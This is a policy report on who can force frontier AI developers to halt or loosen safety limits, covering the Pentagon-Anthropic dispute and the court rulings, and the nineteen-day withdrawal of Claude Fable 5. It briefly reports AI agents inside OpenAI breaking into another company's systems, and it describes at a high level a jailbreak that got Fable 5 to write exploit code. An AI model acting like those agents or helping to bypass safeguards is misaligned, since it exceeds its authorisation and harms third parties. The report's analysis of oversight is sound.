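# Who can make frontier AI developers stop: the leverage of governments and private capital

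## What counts as leverage, a binding commitment and a credible halt?

Frontier AI developers, or labs for short, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI. They train their models on text, images and computer code, using a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. The models can then answer questions, write software or, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developing these models takes more money, chips and legal permission than any developer can supply for itself, so each depends on governments, investors and suppliers.

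Whether any of them could make a developer stop became a practical question in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves its most capable systems, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) broadly backed him. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but cannot slow the others.

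### The parties and what they need from each other

Developers have the models and the people who know how to build them. They need chips, electricity, data-centre space, permission to sell, and enough money to pay for all of this before the revenue arrives.

National governments make the laws, license exports and buy AI for their own offices and armed forces. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments also depend on the companies they regulate for government operations and, in some cases, for investment and taxes.

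The investors in AI developers are venture funds, large technology companies, state investment funds and, once a company lists its shares, the public. They earn a return only if the developer grows, and an investor who wants to leave usually has to find a buyer for the stake.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out data centres that they own. A developer typically reserves capacity through a compute commitment, a long-term contract to pay for chips or data-centre capacity, often whether or not the developer uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. Cloud companies rely on such contracts when they decide to build, and then depend on the payments.

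Nvidia designs most of the processors developers use to train models, and very few factories can make them. Chip makers need orders from cloud companies and developers, and they need export licences to sell to some foreign customers. The roles overlap. Google, for example, trains models, rents out data centres, designs chips and owns part of Anthropic.

### Leverage

Leverage is the power to change what another party does by granting or withholding something it cannot easily replace. It depends on how hard the thing is to replace, which can be quite different from how important it is. A baker cannot work without flour, but a mill that refuses to deliver has almost no leverage, because another mill will deliver in the morning. The baker's landlord does have leverage, because the ovens are in his building and the regular customers live nearby, so a refusal to renew the lease could ruin the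 business.

Leverage weakens with time, because a baker with a year's warning can fit out another shop. It also weakens when a new supplier appears. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a study of how English rulers came to keep their promises to lenders, cites research on medieval debt. Medieval states generally repaid what they owed, but several of the great defaults came after the ruler had found a second and usually richer source of funds. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

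Withholding also hurts the party that withholds, as when a landlord evicts the baker and is left with an empty shop. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains that this makes some large threats hard to believe, using foreign aid as an example. Ending all aid to a country may be so painful for both governments that the recipient doesn't believe the threat. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, because carrying it out would hurt the donor less. The same reasoning applies to a government that could ban a company its own offices rely on, and to a cloud company that could cut off its largest customer.

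### Why a costly promise is hard to believe

A party with leverage can extract a promise, but getting one that will last is harder because the developer's incentives can change after it promises. Suppose a developer announces in January that it will never release a model that fails a certain safety test. The announcement pleases regulators and customers and requires no sacrifice at the time. In September its best model fails the test, a rival has just launched and the investors want revenue. The developer has already received the benefits of promising, and keeping the promise would now only hurt its business. A careful listener could have foreseen this in January and would have discounted the promise from the start, even if the developer was sincere. Schelling gives the extreme case of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him,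 and both want that promise to hold, but they may find no way to make it hold.

Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain from a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet, so a commitment holds only as long as whoever can cancel it refuses to. Promises also require giving up some freedom. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling sees this right as the power to promise, because without it a company could hardly borrow or sign a contract.

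North and Weingast ask how a ruler who can overpower any creditor manages to borrow. They say a ruler can either build a record of responsible behaviour or live under rules that leave no room to break a promise. They find that a good record has seldom been enough, because rulers fought wars, and a ruler whose survival is at stake cares little about next year's credit. In 1617 the English Crown took a forced loan of just under £100,000 and did not repay it until 1628. The Stuart kings also dismissed chief justices who ruled against them. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. A war with France raised the demand for loans in those years, but earlier kings had also needed money badly, and lenders had not trusted them.

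Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that adding veto points can make a government's promises more credible, but that the effect depends on the structure of partisan interests in the society. The English case fits this well enough, since Parliament represented people with wealth to lose. Giving a developer's board or a ministry a veto over changes to a safety promise would do little if its members also wanted to drop the promise.

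Companies also face the problem of trust, and the economist Oliver Williamson studied how they deal with it by exchanging hostages, meaning things of value that a party loses if it walks away. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls credible commitments "reciprocal acts designed to safeguard a relationship", and contrasts them with threats, which one side makes alone to gain an advantage. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, describes a supplier who has to build special equipment for a buyer and loses much of that investment if the buyer cancels. A buyer who posts a bond to cover the loss gets a lower price, as does one who invests in special equipment of its own and so has less reason to cancel. But whoever holds the bond may provoke a breach to keep it. Williamson's example is a king who loves two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage.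 He is better off sending the ugly one, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

Compute commitments resemble these bonds, but they work against a halt because they assure a supplier that the developer will keep going. Every contract that a developer must pay even if it stops makes stopping more expensive. A company with chips to pay for can still keep a model off the market, so Rosenbacke and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the capital behind the labs will not let them slow down.

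### Binding and mutually reinforcing promises

A binding commitment is a promise that someone other than its maker can enforce when keeping it is against the maker's interest. A mutually reinforcing commitment lasts only as long as each side gains from the relationship. The two look the same while the promises are kept. The way to tell them apart is to ask who could still compel the promiser if it would be better off without the other party.

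A compute contract is clearly a binding commitment, because the cloud company can sue for its money. By contrast, when OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, it did so at the request of the US government, and complained about it. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) finds only voluntary agreements behind the delay. If that is right, OpenAI could have refused, but its relationship with Washington would have suffered.

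Mutually reinforcing promises can still be useful. Schelling observes that many agreements hold only because each party values the future deals it would lose by cheating, and game theorists can calculate how valuable those deals must be to deter cheating. He also suggests a way to build trust where none exists. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, both may be tempted to cheat. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment. North and Weingast treat institutions as a complement to reputation, needed when reputation alone fails. A promise about dangerous AI would matter most at those times, when a rival is ahead or the company is short of money.

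An enforcer also needs a reason to act, which weakens the distinction between binding and mutually reinforcing promises. North and Weingast say that a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties must each have an incentive to abide by it after they have signed. But a binding promise still holds after the promiser loses interest, as long as someone else is able and willing to enforce it, whereas a mutually reinforcing promise fails at that point.

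### Four kinds of halt

People who talk about stopping AI can mean quite different acts.

A developer withholds a release when it finishes a model but does not offer it to customers. OpenAI's delay in June 2026 is an example. The developer gives up sales for a time, but it can still use the model internally and keep building the next one.

A withdrawal removes a model that customers already use, so it disrupts their work as well as the developer's income. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages that ended on 1 July. Nobody can fully withdraw a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because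 anyone may hold a copy.

A training pause stops some or all of the work of building new models, while existing ones may stay on sale. Customers notice when a product disappears, but outsiders find a training pause hard to check because a busy data centre looks much the same whether it is training a new model or serving an old one. Schelling concluded from other bargains with this problem that the parties may have to base their agreement on something they can observe instead of what they really care about. For a training pause, that might mean counting chips or metering electricity.

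An industry-wide halt stops frontier training by all developers in a country or in the world. No single company can order one. Two labs that would both prefer to slow down may each keep going for fear that the other will not slow down.

An actor that can order one kind of halt often cannot order another. A chief executive can pause training at her own company but not at a competitor's. A government can use export controls to cut off foreign customers, but those controls do not by themselves stop a training run at home. A cloud company might stop both training and sales at a developer that has no other supplier, but might achieve very little against one that has three others.

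### Five tests for a credible halt

A halt is credible if others have reason to expect that somebody would order it, the developer would obey, and both would keep it up despite the losses. Its credibility doesn't depend on whether it would be wise. The five tests below are this report's own, not an established standard.

1. Authority to order it. Does a law, a contract or a company's own rules entitle this actor to demand this kind of halt, and oblige the developer to comply? A request does not count. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

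2. Practical means. Can the actor enforce the halt if the developer drags its feet, and is the developer technically able to carry it out? Anthropic's trouble in sorting its users turned an order about foreigners into a halt for everybody.

3. Timely information. Will the actor learn of the danger while stopping can still help? In May 2026 OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents inside the company. They did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, and by then the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems.

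4. Willingness to bear the cost. Would the actor give the order knowing what it stands to lose, whether that is revenue, tax, military advantage or the value of its shares? An actor whose income depends on the developer will find this harder than one whose income does not.

5. Staying power if rivals continue. A halt that looks bearable in its first week may not look so after six months in which competitors have kept training. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask the same of any decision to stop: "would it hold if competitors continued?"

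Parts of this list closely resemble other frameworks. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the people in control need information, authority, independence and time. Perez breaks a stop into four dimensions: what can technically be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. His scheme divides questions of evidence more finely than the third test does, but it does not separately address the cost of stopping or the pressure of competition, which is where the theory of commitment predicts that promises will fail.

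Some evidence supports distinguishing the authority to stop an AI system from the practical means of doing so. Perez had two language models code reports of harm from AI systems, and the coding showed no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Harm had already occurred in these incidents, so they provide little evidence about pausing a training run.

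Authority and means are not enough either, even together. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man lay caught in an escalator. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, but none did.

An actor has to pass all five tests, because neither legal authority nor money makes up for failing another test, whether through ignorance or a missing power. It has to pass them separately for each kind of halt and for a stated length of time, because a government might be able to sustain a withdrawal for three weeks but not for a year. Past conduct is better evidence than a written power. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they ask for a test under independent observation. The circumstances of a past halt also matter, because a company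 that stopped when it was comfortably ahead has not shown that it would stop when it was behind.

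## Can a government force a lab to change its safety rules?

In 2025 and 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. Loosening a safety rule is the opposite of a halt, but the dispute shows what a government can do to a developer that refuses it, and it left an unusually detailed record. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which neither side disputes, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

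### The demand and the refusal

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of versions for national-security customers, on looser terms than the public gets. For example, it could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis or offensive cyber operations. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human involvement.

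These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy. At first the Pentagon doesn't seem to have minded the limits. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Amodei argued the point for three months by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He wrote that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous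 warfare. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Yet in February a Pentagon spokesman denied wanting either of the refused uses, saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who sets the limits. Under a lawful-use clause, the limits change whenever the law changes or the government reinterprets it, and the supplier has no say, whereas a contractual ban can change only if both parties agree.

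Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since a government would not force a supplier to deliver if it thought that supplier was too dangerous to use.

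Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

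The formal designation was dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What each legal tool allows

The government's simplest tool is its freedom as a customer. The Pentagon can refuse to sign without the clause it wants, let an agreement expire, or buy from another company. Federal contracts also usually let the government cancel when it no longer wants the work. A company can sue for breach of contract, or claim that officials ended a contract to punish its speech, but it has no general right to be a supplier. This tool only withholds money, so a company can keep its rule if it is willing to lose the sale.

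Hegseth also used two supply-chain statutes. In 2010, Congress passed the law now known as Section 3252 because it feared that foreign attackers might tamper with military technology. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national-security systems when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A company can challenge the exclusion in an ordinary federal court, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. Section 3252 doesn't let the Secretary bar a supplier from other agencies, or order defence contractors to stop using the supplier in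 work unrelated to those systems.

Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is worded more broadly. It covers risk from "any person", including the risk that the person will "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth determined that an urgent national-security interest required immediate action. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Hegseth invoked both statutes against Anthropic in the same week, so two courts judged the same dispute.

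Officials can use either statute to exclude a product from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but not to order a company to rewrite its policy or retrain its model. A supplier may well change its rules to avoid exclusion, but no court could hold it in contempt for refusing.

The Defense Production Act is the only one of these tools that could compel a company to act. The 1950 law lets the President require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other work. It is less clear that he could use it to remove a safety rule. Commerce Department regulations under the Act allow a supplier to reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. An order for a copy of an existing model also differs from an order to train a new one that refuses less. Hegseth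 never carried out his threat to use the Act, so neither court had to decide these questions.

The Pentagon may not have needed to compel Anthropic in practice. It already had Claude on its systems, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model running there. Apart from any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, only the contract prevented the Pentagon from putting Claude to the two forbidden uses. Under the five tests for a halt, the Pentagon had the means to break the rule and also wanted the authority to do so.

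### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by any lawful route. In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim and made the protection permanent.

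On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without them. The first point was not hard to establish. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

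The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. This argument is serious because the ultimatum concerned a contract term and the punishment followed the refusal. Lin rejected it, partly because the two limits had been in place for two years and no one in the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern. Talk of a designation began only after the dispute reached the newspapers. She also thought the orders went far beyond choosing a supplier. The government has some latitude over its own contractors' speech, but in her view a ban on private companies dealing with each other was an act of sovereign power, meant to make a public example of Anthropic.

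Lin based her due-process reasoning on the lack of warning. The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government labels it a danger and takes away its right to compete for contracts. Anthropic learned the grounds for its designation only after it had sued. Lin thought a hearing would have mattered, because the main danger described in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access. The government then raised a different concern, that the company might one day deliver a "poisoned" update.

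Administrative law requires an agency to stay within its statute, follow the required steps and give its real reasons. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin found that Section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nobody had discussed less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext, citing Michael's friendly email and the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

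Anthropic argued that the President has no power at all to tell agencies to stop using a company's products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. She ruled against the directive because it was retaliation without due process. Her order still allows the government to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, so a president who stopped buying quietly and for a defensible reason might have much less trouble in court.

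### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government's best argument is that a buyer cannot fully inspect a large AI model, so it has to trust the people who trained it. Michael told the court that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon call it in real time to seek an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

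A commander has reason to worry about a tool that may refuse an order during an operation. That worry would justify the Pentagon buying a different model, which nobody disputes it may do. It is a much weaker reason to bar an aircraft maker from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin also noted that the government conceded Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

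The D.C. Circuit has been more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict. The court decided who should bear the risk of delay and did not settle whether the designation was lawful. But its decision left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in force, thirteen days after Lin had blocked the parallel one.

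At the hearing in May, the judges returned to the problem of inspection. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". After Lin's final judgment in August, the Pentagon told the appeals court that her ruling did not help Anthropic there. It argued that the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported on 3 September.

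On 25 September the D.C. Circuit agreed with the Pentagon, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of Section 4713, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract.

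Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

The two courts can both be right about the word "adversary", because it appears in Section 3252 but not in Section 4713. Their rulings on retaliation and fair process are harder to reconcile, because the same officials acted in the same week over the same dispute. Lin refused to assume that a hearing would have changed nothing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said in its petition that the D.C. Circuit majority found a hearing would have made no difference.

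Katsas's reading of "manipulate" could matter well beyond this case. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, as one of their main safeguards. If this training counts as manipulation whatever the reason for it, the Pentagon could probably find a supply-chain risk in almost any commercial model whose refusals it disliked. It would still have to show that its fear was reasonable, but a contract dispute seems to provide much of the evidence for that. Anthropic made a similar complaint in its 13 October request for a rehearing, saying the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor.

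The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's judgment make a rehearing more likely than usual.

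For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Other agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it in their non-Pentagon work.

### How much pressure the government applied

The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage, because it was worth at most 200 million dollars over two years and Anthropic expected to lose far more from the wider ban. An Anthropic executive told the court that the full set of measures would cut revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least ten times the contract's maximum value. The estimate comes from an interested party, though Lin noted that the government had not rebutted it.

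Nearly all of this extra pressure came through other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how a connection with it might affect them. Defence contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model even for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. The threat could have this effect without a sound legal basis, because a contractor that depends on the Pentagon has little reason to risk that income to test whether Hegseth's announcement was valid, especially as the Pentagon can quietly stop hiring it.

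Anthropic still kept growing, and the government told Lin that the rise in the company's revenue and valuation since the spring proved it had suffered no real harm. Lin gave the argument little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company during those months. She was right that the figures don't show how Anthropic would have fared under the full ban. But the Section 4713 exclusion remained in force after 8 April, so the company's growth does suggest that it could afford to lose the Pentagon's business as long as it kept its other customers. A smaller developer, or one with more of its sales in defence, might have given in during the last week of February.

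The government also found Anthropic hard to do without. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Around the same time, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos, even though the agency is part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk. Schelling's point about large threats applies here, because a full ban would have deprived the government of a model it wanted.

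A threat also works only if giving in will end it. Hegseth's ultimatum seemed to promise this, but the government later told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. If so, Anthropic had less reason to sign, and other developers will have less reason to trust a similar offer.

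### What the pressure changed

The pressure failed to achieve its stated aim, since Anthropic had not dropped either of its two limits by the time the courts ruled. Ordinary bargaining achieved more than the threats did, because Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks, before anyone mentioned a designation. Anthropic kept negotiating until at least 4 March, and Michael's email suggests that a compromise was near. The order does not describe the draft's terms on the two limits, so Anthropic may have been ready to soften them.

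Nothing outside Anthropic obliged it to hold out. Its two limits restricted the Pentagon, but Anthropic could have waived them at any time, and no customer or regulator could have sued to stop it. (That same month, it did weaken a separate rule, its pledge to pause development.) The two limits survived because Amodei and his colleagues were willing to accept the consequences, and because an injunction limited those consequences within a month. A developer with the same limits and a more anxious board might have waived them.

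The Pentagon could also get what it wanted by buying from another developer. Lin's order does not set out the terms of OpenAI's contract, but it describes an internal memo in which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. A rival's angry memo is weak evidence of what a contract says. But Hegseth's January order required lawful-use language in every AI contract, so OpenAI probably accepted some version of it, perhaps with technical safeguards alongside. Hegseth also said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If he was including Google and xAI, this suggests that they accepted such language too, though he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

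One developer's refusal has a limited effect when a competitor is willing to sell. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, at least on paper, but it could not keep a competitor's AI out of them. A government that wants a safeguard gone can buy from the competitor instead, which costs less than a lawsuit and doesn't require a judge's approval.

The punishment may also have influenced people it did not target. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those who understand the technology best. Both groups were arguing for Anthropic, and neither could name a developer that had changed a rule out of fear. Such a change would be hard to detect, because a company that quietly drops a restriction before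 negotiations begin leaves no record of it.

In 2024, researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI policy group, used the term "soft nationalization" for a future in which the US government gradually gains control of AI labs through regulation, contracts and oversight, without taking ownership. Parts of the Anthropic dispute fit this description. The Pentagon tried to use a contract to decide how a private company's model may behave, and it raised the possibility of using the law to compel delivery. The designation fits badly because it pushed the company away from the state. A government that excludes a developer gives up the clearances, joint testing and regular contact through which it might have influenced it. Two federal courts also reviewed the officials' actions, and one struck down most of them, which is a stronger check than the word "nationalization" suggests.

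The dispute also provides little evidence that Washington already controls the labs enough to stop them. None of the tools Hegseth used would have let him halt a training run or keep Claude from private customers who do no government work. When the government did force two Anthropic models off the market that June, it used export controls.

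## Which governments can stop a frontier model, and has any done so?

The United States has once made a developer withdraw a frontier model from customers worldwide, and the withdrawal lasted nineteen days. The European Commission has had explicit legal powers over such models since August 2026, though it is unclear whether it has used them. Both governments' powers cover the release and use of finished models and give officials little or no control over training.

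### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. It sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model.

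Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

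In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they need controls to determine their users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the same directive and keep serving its American customers, so the next halt of this kind would be much smaller.

The government has not published the directive, and most of the public account of its reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter cited national-security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude to its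 own cloud customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested older and weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, and said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is transparent,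 fair and based on technical facts.

The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best argument, because a recall protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its account became less favourable over time. On 12 June it described the findings as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June, though it may not have had the full evidence on the first day. Officials may also have cared less about these flaws than about how quickly someone had got past the safeguards. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards before the launch. If so, the government learned of the bypass from a private company's researchers after the model was on sale.

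### An order with no published legal basis

Perez notes that the government never said which law it used to issue the directive. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes it as a licence requirement, which would fit the ordinary export rules. Under those rules, the Commerce Department can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a product. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's staff.

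If the department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for such controls, Anthropic would have struggled to challenge the June directive in court. That law exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary judicial review, although a company can still raise constitutional claims. Judge Lin had much more to examine under the supply-chain law that Hegseth used against Anthropic in March, because that law required written findings and consultation. Anthropic chose to comply with the directive and negotiate, so no court has tested its legality.

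On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. In addition, Anthropic promised to

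- give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards,
- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks,
- provide staff and computing power for joint research, and
- work with other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, but it is unclear which of them the department insisted on. Anthropic announced the commitments in a blog post, and nothing in it suggests that a court could enforce them. The pressure on Anthropic to keep them probably comes from the chance that the department would send another letter. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

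Perez finds the staged return more orderly than most of the law on stopping AI, which barely addresses when a halted system may restart. But the conditions were negotiated privately, so a second developer in the same position would not know in advance what it had to fix, or how long its model could be kept off the market if it refused.

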